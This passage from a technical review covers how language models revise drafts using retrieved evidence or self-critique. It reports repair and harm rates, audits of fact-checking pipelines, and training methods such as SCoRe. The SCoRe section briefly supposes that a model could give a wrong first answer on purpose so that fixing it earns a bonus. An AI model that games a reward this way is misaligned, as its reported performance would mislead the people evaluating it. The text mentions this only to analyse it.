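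*RE-EX* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) added a step between finding evidence and editing, in which the model explains what is wrong with the draft. In one case, the model wrote that the draft gave the United States 94 operating nuclear reactors when the correct number was 93, then revised the draft. With web evidence, GPT-3.5 corrected 52% of false facts when it explained the errors first and 25% when it did not. For GPT-4 the gap was much smaller, 50% against 45%, so stronger models may need the explanation less. The measure can count a false fact as corrected when the model only deletes it.

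RARR, CRITIC and RE-EX all search the web for new evidence, so they can correct an answer even when the model's memory and the supplied passage are both wrong, if the search finds a better source.

### How one mistake leads to the next

Errors can begin when the system splits the draft into claims. Each claim has to make sense on its own, because the support check may not see the rest of the draft. For *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks veterinary answers, researchers inspected 120 pieces of text and the claims made from them. They found problems in 11, such as a slight change of meaning or a pronoun with nothing to refer to, and judged most minor. A claim that still contains several facts can cause more trouble. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes compound claims that passed the check although the evidence supported only part of them.

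A search can also confirm the error. One draft that Gao and colleagues studied named California as the state that produces the most peaches. A search using the whole sentence found an article that repeated the claim. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article, which reported that South Carolina had overtaken California. Genuine but irrelevant evidence can lead the system to change a correct claim. When a draft correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC, RARR changed NBC to MeTV because it had found a page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns.

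Splitting a draft also helps less if every claim gets the same evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using Twitter rumours paired with news articles. Without splitting, a model had an F1 score of 0.56 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of a system's positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). The score rose to 0.63 when people had labelled each part as true or false and matched it with its own evidence. With the same labels but all the evidence repeated for each part, it was 0.59, and that gain over 0.56 could be due to chance. When a model supplied the labels and each part again got all the evidence, the score fell to 0.43. Labels of "unverified" did less damage than confident wrong ones.

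Later steps cannot easily make up for a poor search. As *The Warrant Gap* (2026) points out, a verifier can reject a claim but cannot add evidence that an earlier step failed to select. The support check can be wrong even when the evidence is good. To keep a model from approving its own mistakes, the news-correction system in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) gives the check to a jury of models that take no part in extracting or rewriting claims.

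When Gao and colleagues removed the step that checks for disagreement between the draft and the evidence, RARR edited sentences that the evidence did not contradict. One draft stated that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. RARR found a page about ships' ballast water as a general route for invasive species and changed the cause to ballast water. An edit can also make the rest of the answer inconsistent with the correction. RARR correctly changed the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

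A strict editing prompt can limit such damage. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) uses one that restricts the model to editing the flagged claims. The model must correct claims that contradict the input, keep those that the input supports, remove those it cannot verify, and add no new facts. This protects the unflagged text, but it doesn't help if the check has flagged a correct claim.

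### An audit of the whole process

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared them with the guideline text. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claim the smaller model had refuted, for up to three rounds. Knowledge conflicts can arise in this setting because a model may remember an older edition of a guideline.

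The researchers ran every question three times with each of four search settings, or 1,920 runs in all. They then examined all 606 claims that the first check had refuted:

| What the audit found | Claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 |
| The claim agreed with the guidelines, and the check was wrong | 235 |
| The claim agreed with another medical source | 50 |
| The claim followed a different edition of the guidelines | 37 |

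Fewer than half of the refutations identified real errors. When a refutation is mistaken, the refiner is told to fix a correct claim. After repeated claims were merged, the check had refuted 75 correct claims, and 15 of them ended up wrong. Of the 59 distinct real errors, 38 ended up corrected with no further problem.

Rechecking the edited text did not reliably catch damage from the edits, because the same model ran both checks. Between 85% and 95% of the runs ended with no refuted claims, depending on the search setting. A run could end this way because the refiner fixed the error, because it weakened the claim until the check passed, or because the second check missed the error. Among the claims still refuted in the final answers, 49 were real errors, and the correction process had introduced 17 of them.

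Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a real error. This figure is too low because it counts only errors that the check still flagged at the end. A doctor reviewed 100 claims that the check had accepted and found that five were wrong. Adjusted for how the researchers chose the sample, this suggests that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong. The range is wide (95 to 963), but the check may well have missed more errors than the 284 it caught. Its results also varied from run to run. A single run found 36% to 41% of the 59 known errors, while three runs together found 71% to 80%.

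### Delete, substitute or rewrite?

After a claim fails the check, the system must choose what to do with it. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three options on RAGTruth. This dataset contains 17,790 answers from six older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). The models answered questions, summarized texts and described businesses from structured data, and human annotators marked any text that the source did not support.

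A fine-tuned Llama 2 13B model first checked 2,700 test answers and flagged 916 as likely to contain unsupported text. Annotators had found such text in 740 of those but not in the other 176. The model missed another 203 answers with unsupported text, which the system then left unedited. This model was the best of five training runs, so a typical run would probably have produced a less accurate detector.

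A simple program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims, without using a language model. Another model, Qwen2.5 32B, compared each claim with the source. The system turned the model's token probabilities into a support score:

P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.2 and "No" a probability of 0.6, for example, the score would be 0.25. Claims below 0.5 failed, which sent 3,014 of them to be edited in one of three ways:

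- **Deletion** removed every failed claim.
- **Substitution** replaced the claim with the most similar fragment of the source, or deleted it if the replacement failed a further check.
- **Rewriting** used Qwen2.5 7B to produce a corrected claim. If the new claim failed the further check, the system tried substitution and then deletion.

The further check looked for numbers, dates and names that were not in the source, then ran the support check on the new text.

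One of the failed claims was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source included the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both facts because the program had left them in one claim during the first step. If it had separated them, deletion could have removed the date alone. Substitution used the source's own sentence, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

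Three models then judged the edited answers. The lower rows of the table give the percentage of answers in which each judge found at least one unsupported phrase.

| | Unedited | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Faulty according to Qwen2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
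| Faulty according to Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Faulty according to Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Deletion removed the most unsupported text, while rewriting kept the most of the answer. But the rewriting version still deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 failed claims, more than half. It rewrote 913 and replaced 459 with source text.

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, which was likely given the test's design. Every version keeps the claims that passed the support check, but substitution and rewriting also add text that deletion leaves out. Since a single unsupported phrase makes an answer faulty, the added text gives a judge more chances to find one.

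The levels differ because some judges are much stricter than others. Before any editing, Gemma flagged 98% of the answers that annotators had marked as clean, compared with 78% for Llama and 74% for Qwen. A strict judge also registers less improvement. If Gemma flags five phrases and editing removes four, the answer still counts as faulty. Qwen2.5 32B recorded the largest improvement, but it had also run the support check, so its judgement was not independent. The order of the methods is therefore more reliable than the size of any gain.

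The support check found most of the errors but also raised many false alarms. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to the annotations. The check flagged 2,584 of these, but only 1,035 contained text that annotators had marked, a precision of 0.40. Those 1,035 were 86% of the claims with marked text, a recall of 0.86. Editing only claims with a score below 0.1 would have raised precision only to 0.46 and lowered recall to 0.79. *LEMON* (2026) also used Qwen2.5 32B to mark unsupported text, and false alarms were again the model's main error.

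As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers that the detector had flagged by mistake. The edited answers made up about 8% of the 1,757 test answers that annotators had marked as clean. With deletion, they lost an average of 2.7 claims each. Some of the edits may have been justified. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a new round of annotation that found unsupported text in 676 RAGTruth answers originally marked as having none.

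Nobody measured whether the edited answers were still useful, and the amount of text kept is a poor measure of usefulness. In one business description, substitution replaced a claim about a classy, casual ambiance with a remark from the source that the menu was confusing, and the new sentence was counted as text kept. Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that a system can also improve its score for unsupported text by deleting more of the answer. Without ratings from readers, their results do not show which method is best.

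### Testing a short answer

Deleting a conflicting claim makes little sense when the whole answer is one name or date. For such answers, *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) treats the draft as a hypothesis and searches for evidence that could confirm or refute it.

In one example, the question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. After an ordinary web search, the model drafted the answer "Collin Roesler". The system then searched again using the question, the question plus the drafted name, and the name alone. These searches found a list of winners that gave Annick Bricaud for 2018, and the refiner changed the answer.

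The refiner either keeps the draft or revises it, and must quote a piece of evidence for any change. A program then checks the proposed answer against fixed rules. If the question asks for a date or number, the answer must contain one, and at least part of that date or number must appear in the quoted evidence. A new name must share at least one significant word with the evidence. If the proposed answer fails a check, the system returns the draft.

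These rules block changes that have no visible basis, but they don't guard against incorrect evidence. In one case, the system had correctly dated the boxer Manny Pacquiao's wedding to May 10, 1999, but changed the year to 2000 after finding an unreliable timeline. In another case, the evidence concerned a slightly different question. The system was asked who had appointed a chief justice of India, and it changed its answer from the president who made the appointment to the prime minister whose government was behind it.

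Huang and Deng compared CounterRefine with a baseline that used the same model and search tool but searched only once and did not reconsider its answer. They tested both systems on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and on 300 questions from HotpotQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for SimpleQA and exact-match scores for HotpotQA.

| Test | Model | Baseline | CounterRefine |
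|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 67.7 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 | 67.3 | 73.1 |
| HotpotQA, 300 questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| HotpotQA, 300 questions | GPT-5 | 68.0 | 71.7 |

On SimpleQA, the version of CounterRefine with Claude changed only 5.6% of the answers, and far more of those changes corrected an answer than made it wrong. The complete system clearly beats a single search on this test. However, it also searches more often, gives the model a second look at the question, includes the draft in the search and tidies the wording of the revised answer, and any of these could account for the gain.

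Huang and Deng tried to separate these effects on the HotpotQA questions. When the second round used only the original question, without the drafted answer, both models scored exactly the same as with the full method. Simply asking the model to reconsider gave 74.7 for Claude and 72.0 for GPT-5, close to the full system's scores. However, this version of HotpotQA was a poor test of the search method because it supplies ten paragraphs with each question. The first search could already return ten, so a second search could find little or nothing new.

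A better test would repeat the comparison on SimpleQA, where the system searches the open web, and give the baseline the same number of searches. This matters because, as in the peach example, a search that contains the draft's own claim can bring up pages that repeat the mistake. CounterRefine reduces this risk by also searching with the plain question. Huang and Deng ran each test only once and did not compare their system with RARR, CRITIC or Chain-of-Verification. Their results support checking a short answer a second time, but they don't show that CounterRefine's way of checking is better than the others.

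### What a finished draft makes possible

A system can use a finished draft to make its search more specific. In another SimpleQA case, the system first answered "1940s" when asked when a politician had joined a party. A search that included this answer found the exact year, 1942.

A reviser can also delete a sentence if it finds no supporting evidence, whereas a token-by-token decoder cannot remove words it has already written. Developers have to decide how readily the reviser should delete unsupported claims. RARR tends to keep them, which preserves sound statements that need no source but also leaves some invented ones in place.

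Because the search starts from particular claims, the system can show the reader its sources. RARR returns the edited text with up to five snippets, chosen to cover as many of its search questions as possible. Gao and colleagues caution that parts of the text may still lack support.

Finally, the system can record what it changed and why. In the cardiology system, each check produced a verdict and a short reason, usually with a reference to the guideline text, and every rewrite could be traced to the claims that prompted it. Masimov and colleagues used this record to find the 235 mistaken refutations. They also used it to give the same evidence to a second model and compare the verdicts. Of the accepted claims that the doctor reviewed, 11 had a different verdict from the second model. Three of those 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. A hospital with little time for manual review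 could start with the claims on which the two verdicts differ.

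## How often does revision repair an answer, and how often does it spoil a correct one?

Two revisers can raise average accuracy by the same amount while spoiling very different numbers of correct answers. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) compares a hypothetical system that repairs 3% of all drafts and spoils none with another that repairs 13% and spoils 10%. Both raise accuracy by 3 points, but the second system's developer has good reason to find out which drafts it should leave alone.

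Comparing two averages cannot reveal this. A tester has to grade both the draft and the revision for every question, which gives one of four paired outcomes:

| | Revision right | Revision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft right** | Preserved | Harm |
| **Draft wrong** | Repair | Still wrong |

A repair adds one correct answer, a harm removes one, and the other two outcomes change nothing. The expected gain from revising a given draft is therefore

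expected gain = P(repair) − P(harm)

A model's confidence in its draft is not enough to predict whether revision will repair or spoil it. If the draft is probably right, revision probably has nothing to repair, but whether it preserves or spoils the answer depends on the evidence and the refiner.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the same balance for a whole test. Let A be the share of drafts that are right, r the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and h the share of right drafts that it harms. Then

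change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × h

The more drafts are already correct, the fewer of them revision can spoil, as a percentage, and still improve accuracy. Suppose revision repairs 30% of wrong drafts (r) and spoils 5% of correct ones (h). If half the drafts are correct, accuracy rises by 15 − 2.5 = 12.5 points. If 90% are correct, revision gains 3 points and loses 4.5, a net loss of 1.5 points.

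### Repairs and harms on 25,870 questions

Kashani Motlagh's group measured these outcomes for Llama 3.1 8B. The model first answered each question closed-book. A search system then fetched five Wikipedia passages, and the model received the question, its draft and the passages, with an instruction to keep the draft unless the evidence clearly supported another answer. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged both answers against a list of accepted ones. More than half of the questions came from PopQA, another set of short factual questions, and the rest came from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The passages were unaltered, so the test was closer to ordinary RAG than NQ-Swap is.

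The researchers tried three search methods. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, while dense passage retrieval (DPR) compares numerical representations of the query's meaning and each passage's meaning. The third method used a model called MonoT5 to rerank the BM25 results by relevance. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| | DPR | BM25 | BM25, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
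| Drafts right | 47.4 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Repairs | 9.3 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Harms | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Revisions right | 53.7 | 54.6 | 57.8 |
| Draft or revision right | 56.7 | 58.0 | 60.8 |

Always revising raised the score by 6 to 10 points, and revision repaired at least three answers for every one it spoiled. The last row shows the score if the better of the draft and the revision were always chosen. This score is higher than the score for always revising by exactly the harm rate.

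With DPR, revision repaired 17.7% of the wrong drafts and spoiled 6.4% of the right ones. At those rates, revision would stop improving accuracy once 73% of the drafts were right, but the rates vary by dataset. On TriviaQA, 78% of the drafts were right and revision still raised accuracy by 4.5 points, because it repaired a third of the wrong drafts and spoiled only 3.6% of the right ones. A developer therefore needs to measure both rates on the questions the system will face.

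The rates also depend on the model. Revision harmed 1.2% to 1.6% of all drafts with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 3.1% to 4.5% with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 7B.

These figures rely on an automatic judge. To check it, one person labelled 480 pairs without knowing which answers were drafts, and agreed with the judge on 94.5% of the outcomes. In the 470 pairs with clear labels, this person found repairs in 8.5% and harms in 5.7%. The judge's harm rate on the same pairs was 5.5%, so the difference from the main results comes from the sample, not from lenient judging. With so few pairs, the net gain of 2.8 points could be due to chance.

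### How a right draft becomes wrong

One question was who Henry VIII's second wife was. Llama's draft answer, Anne Boleyn, was correct. The top passage described a film about the king and mentioned the execution of "his second wife, Anne Boleyn", then his marriages to Jane Seymour and Anne of Cleves. The refiner changed the answer to Anne of Cleves. Llama's memory and the passage gave the same answer, so the error arose only because the refiner misread the passage.

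In other cases, the retrieved passages didn't address the question. Llama correctly dated the Golden State Warriors' first basketball championship to 1947, but the search returned pages about the team's seasons from 2015 to 2018, and the refiner changed the year to 2015. Llama also correctly named Sacha Gervasi as a writer of the film *The Terminal*, but the search returned passages about *The Terminator*, and the refiner changed the answer to one of that film's writers.

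Revision spoiled correct drafts much more often when the passages did not contain the right answer. With DPR, it spoiled 16.5% of them when none of the five passages contained an accepted answer, and 2.7% when at least three did.

Improving the search with reranking removed little of the harm. Compared with plain BM25, reranking raised the number of repairs from 2,737 to 3,473 but lowered the number of harms only from 862 to 792. It reduced the number of correct drafts for which no passage contained an accepted answer from 3,309 to 1,992, but the harm rate among such drafts rose from 16.6% to 21.1%. This may be because a reranker selects passages that look relevant, and a relevant-looking passage without the answer may mislead the refiner more than an obviously unrelated one.

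In 78% to 86% of these errors, the new, wrong answer appeared in the retrieved text, so a simple support check like CounterRefine's, which requires a new name to share a word with the evidence, would have accepted it.

### Predicting the effect of a revision

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also trained a model to decide, before the refiner writes anything, whether to revise the draft. They generated drafts and revisions for 134,847 training questions, so they knew the outcome of revising each draft. They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to estimate the probabilities of repair, harm and no change from the question, the draft, the five passages and the revision instructions. The system revises if the probability of repair minus the probability of harm exceeds a threshold chosen on separate questions.

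On average over three training runs, this policy scored 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than always revising, which is 36% to 41% of the gain a perfect choice would give. It kept 94% to 96% of the repairs, but even with a large training set it also let through 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions.

The policy's decisions depended most on the evidence. Its gain fell to about 0.2 points when the researchers trained it with passages from other questions. Without the draft, the gain was 0.6 to 0.7 points.

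A model trained only to predict whether the draft was correct, with the same training budget and inputs as the full policy, performed nearly as well. The differences were 0.2 to 0.7 points, and only the one for DPR was statistically significant. When the system instead asked Llama whether its draft was true, it revised 85% to 93% of the drafts and gained less than 0.1 point over always revising.

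### Writing a fresh answer instead

Besides keeping the draft or revising it, a RAG system can write a fresh answer from the question and the passages without seeing the draft. The researchers generated such answers for Llama and OLMo and trained another model to estimate whether the draft, the fresh answer and the revision were each correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for fixed strategies and for choices based on those estimates.

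| Model and search method | Always revise | Always fresh | Choose draft or revision | Choose draft or fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPR | 53.7 | 49.1 | 55.0 | 57.1 |
| Llama, BM25 | 54.6 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 58.3 |
| Llama, BM25 reranked | 57.8 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, DPR | 40.6 | 41.6 | 43.5 | 47.5 |
| OLMo, BM25 | 41.8 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 48.1 |
| OLMo, BM25 reranked | 47.4 | 49.6 | 48.8 | 53.4 |

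Choosing between the draft and a fresh answer beat choosing between the draft and its revision by about 2 points for Llama and 4 or more for OLMo. This held for Llama even though its fresh answers were less accurate overall than its revisions. Fresh answers helped more because they were right more often on the questions where the draft was wrong, whereas a refiner that reads the draft often repeats it, leaving no alternative to choose.

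Offering the revision as a third option did not significantly improve accuracy for either model. With Llama and DPR, the revision was the only correct answer of the three on 181 of the 25,870 questions, and the model choosing among the answers selected it on few of those.

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, reached a similar result with a different method. They had one model revise another's answers and compared this with letting the reviser answer alone. On 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 33.3%, and revision by the stronger Gemini Flash raised this to 87.4%. Gemini Flash scored 89.9% without seeing any draft, so the gain over GPT-4o-mini is not evidence that revision helped. On programming problems, weak drafts did real harm, and the strong model did better with an empty program template than with the weak model's code. Drafts helped mostly when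 a strong model wrote them and a weaker one revised them.

Tests of revision on short factual questions should therefore include a fresh answer as a baseline. The case is less clear for long answers, which Kashani Motlagh and colleagues did not test. A refiner can correct one claim in a long answer and keep the rest, while a fresh answer may introduce new errors elsewhere.

### When evidence should override a belief

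Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, derive a rule for how much weight outside evidence deserves. Let P(a) be the probability that a model gives to a complete answer a before it uses a tool such as a Wikipedia search. Let Q(a) be the probability that the tool's output supports, and λ a weight between 0 and 1. The revised belief is

R(a) ∝ P(a)^(1−λ) × Q(a)^λ

This is the interpolation formula that Jiang and colleagues used for decoders, with λ in place of τ. A decoder applies it to each possible next token, whereas here it applies to whole answers.

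The effect is easiest to see in the log-odds of the right answer against all others:

revised log-odds = (1 − λ) × (log-odds before) + λ × (log-odds from the tool)

Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and the tool's output supports it at 70%. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.85. With λ = 0.5, the revised log-odds are 1.52, or a probability of 82%. The revision lowers the probability of the right answer even though the evidence favours it.

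A system cannot know beforehand what a tool will return, so the rule uses the expected log-odds of the right answer, averaged over possible outputs. Zhao's group measure loss as the negative logarithm of the revised probability of the right answer. If p is the probability before the tool is used, the slope of the expected loss at λ = 0 is

slope = −(1 − p) × (expected log-odds from the tool − log-odds before)

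When the tool's expected support is weaker than the model's belief, this slope is positive. Because the loss curve is convex, the loss keeps rising as λ grows, so the best weight is zero. When the expected support is stronger, a small weight on the evidence reduces the loss. Evidence should therefore override a strong belief in the right answer only if its expected support for that answer is even stronger.

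A running system cannot apply this rule directly, because the right answer is unknown. A confidently wrong model has low log-odds for the right answer and should use the evidence, but its confidence looks the same as that of a confidently right model.

Zhao and colleagues tested the rule retrospectively on 84,347 belief changes in Qwen3-Coder-30B as it used tools to answer multiple-choice questions. They estimated the tool's expected support from similar cases. When the model's belief in the right answer was stronger than that support, 15.2% of the changes turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 0.5% otherwise. Part of this gap is built in, because only a model that starts with the right answer can lose it. The researchers therefore kept each starting belief and shuffled the changes among examples. In the group with stronger beliefs, the model's belief in the right answer fell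 from above 50% to below it in 15.3% of the real cases, compared with 6.1% after shuffling and 10.2% after shuffling only among questions of similar difficulty from the same dataset. The effect remains under both controls, but it is smaller than the first comparison suggests.

This can happen even when the tool is right. In one multiple-choice question about the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85, the model gave a probability of 0.99 to the correct option, which combined the number 98,770 with an equivalent formula. A Python program confirmed both parts. The model then switched to an option with only the number, on the grounds that a single value was more direct.

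How often a model abandons a correct answer also depends on how the prompt presents the evidence. One experiment took questions that three models had answered correctly and confidently, then added the same misleading clue with different wording around it. On average, the models abandoned the right answer 69% of the time when asked to reflect, 50% when the clue was presented as tool output, and 19% when they were also told to limit the tool's authority. The experiment used questions on which a tool had already misled a model, so these rates do not show how often such harm occurs in general.

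CASE, a practical method, resembles the choice between a draft and a fresh RAG answer. It generates one answer with tools and one without, then selects the one whose final probabilities are more concentrated on a single option. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, this scored 57.3%, compared with 53.6% for choosing at random whenever the two answers differed. Better selection can't fix every disagreement, because in more than 40% of them both answers were wrong.

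### Revision without outside evidence

A model can also review its draft without new evidence, but early results were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Earlier experiments had reported gains because they used the known correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so they never revised a correct draft. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction worked mainly with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning.

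Newer models do better, but mostly on tasks where they can check the answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to critique and revise their own work. The table shows results for two of them, with repairs and harms as percentages of all questions. The Gemini column uses Gemini 3 Pro for the first two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam.

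| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5: repairs | harms | Gemini Pro: repairs | harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a logical formula | 17.9 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (BBEH) | 12.8 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Expert exam (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11.0 | 8.5 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

Neither model spoiled any correct solutions to the logical formulas, where a model can test an answer by substituting the values. On the expert exam, Gemini's accuracy rose by 1.2 points, although it changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones. Factual questions are usually more like the exam, because a model cannot confirm a remembered date by rereading the question.

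Zhang found mixed results for 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, in 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and in 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Prompts that pushed the models to change their answers increased the number of correct answers spoiled more than the number of wrong answers repaired.

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gain on mathematics, rising from 17.4% to 43.0% after revision, even though revision made 19% of its right answers wrong. The starting score is suspiciously low, since the older Llama 2 70B scored 62.0% on a sample of the same problems in tests by Huang and colleagues. They warned that a weak first prompt can make revision look useful, which may have happened here.

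Models trained to reason at length are not consistently better at revision. On the mathematics problems, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 repaired 130 wrong answers and spoiled 44 correct ones, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 and spoiled 31. About half of Phi's first attempts hit a token limit, so its result may not reflect normal use. In a much smaller test from *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers when asked "Are you sure?"

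Reasoning models also review their work before they answer, which may leave less for a later revision to fix. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied what eight such models did on mathematics problems after first reaching an answer. More than 90% of the further checks kept the same answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra checking used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

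The same revision method can work better with outside information. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested Reflexion, a method of repeated self-criticism, with and without external tools on a sample of about 100 HotpotQA questions. Averaged over several models, Reflexion raised accuracy by 7.2 points with tools and lowered it by 11.2 points without them.

Models sometimes fail to correct themselves for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) inserted identical errors either into a user's message or into a model's own unfinished answer. On average, 14 models without reasoning training were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. Presenting a draft to the refiner as someone else's work might therefore improve results,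 but probably only modestly. When Tsui moved errors that models had actually made into a user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

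## Can a model be trained to revise conflicting knowledge?

Most of the refiners described so far were ordinary models following a prompt. Developers can also train a model to handle conflicts, with different aims. In the Amazon Web Services example, the model learned that Andy Jassy is chief executive, but a passage names Matt Garman. Training could teach the model to reconsider a draft that names Jassy, or to weigh its memory against the passage before it writes anything. It could also put Garman's name into the weights, so that the conflict no longer arises.

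Training has clearly improved how well models revise mathematics and code, and how closely they follow a passage. There is less evidence that it teaches them to tell which source is right. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another.

### Rewarding a better second attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduces SCoRe, which trains a single model to solve a problem and then improve its solution without outside feedback. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. The model was then told that its solution might contain an error, but not whether it did, and its second attempt gave the correct remainder, 3.

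One way to train a model to revise its answers is to have it imitate examples of wrong solutions paired with corrected versions. Kumar and colleagues found that this made the model better at correcting the collected mistakes but worse at correcting its own, because training changed the mistakes it made. The model also learned to leave most answers unchanged. When the examples included correct answers that stayed correct after revision, one version of the model didn't fix any wrong answers in the test or make any correct ones wrong.

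Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model trains on its own attempts. A program checks each final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Rewarding only the second attempt still fails to teach revision, because on the training problems the model can earn the same reward by improving a weak first attempt or by solving the problem at once and repeating the solution. In the experiment, both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow.

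SCoRe therefore trains the model in two stages:

1. Only a right second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the token distribution of the first attempt close to the original model's. Since the first attempt can hardly improve, the model earns more only by learning to change its answer.
2. Both attempts earn rewards, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The second also earns a bonus of α × (second reward − first reward).

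With α = 10, a repair has a reward of 11, two right attempts have a reward of 2, and a harm has a reward of −9. In principle, a model could learn to give a wrong answer first so that it can repair it. That did not happen on mathematics, where the first attempts also improved. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems, as percentages of all problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Repairs | Harms |
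|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating corrected solutions | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, one attempt | 61.8 | 59.4 | – | – |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | – | – |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Revision improved mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where this happened fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose by only about one percentage point. SCoRe's final score, after two attempts, was 2.6 points higher than the 61.8% reached by a model trained to answer once. Revision helped more on programming problems, where Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe scored 52.4% on the first attempt and 64.6% on the second.

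### Keeping a right answer under challenge

In a knowledge conflict, the model has to respond to a text that contradicts it, which is different from rereading its own work. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, tested something closer to this by showing models an argument against their first answer and recording whether the final answer was right.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B with several methods, including SCoRe and a simpler one called Revise-RL. Revise-RL has a single stage. The model reviews its answer, and is rewarded if its final answer is right and penalised if it abandons a right answer. In the researchers' own method, Self-Disagreement, the model answers, writes a case against its answer, judges whether that case reaches the right conclusion, and answers again. The rewards depend on both answers and the judgement.

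In one comparison, every version received the original model's first answers to 327 questions and the same counterarguments from 17 challengers. The table shows how often each version kept a right answer against a wrong challenge, and how often it accepted a right challenge to a wrong answer.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: keeps right answer | accepts right challenge | Gemma 2 9B: keeps right answer | accepts right challenge |
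|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.4 | 84.0 | 24.8 | 93.2 |
| Revise-RL | 49.7 | 86.1 | 25.3 | 94.9 |
| SCoRe | 49.6 | 88.3 | 31.9 | 93.1 |
| Self-Disagreement | 89.4 | 58.3 | 89.4 | 63.0 |

In the resistance state, a model keeps a right answer when challenged, and in the correction state, it accepts a right challenge. SCoRe and Revise-RL barely changed the rate of either state on Qwen3-8B, and SCoRe helped only a little on Gemma. The restraint that SCoRe teaches for reviewing an answer without a challenge therefore did not carry over to an explicit challenge. This is a hard test for both methods, though, because neither included opposing arguments in training.

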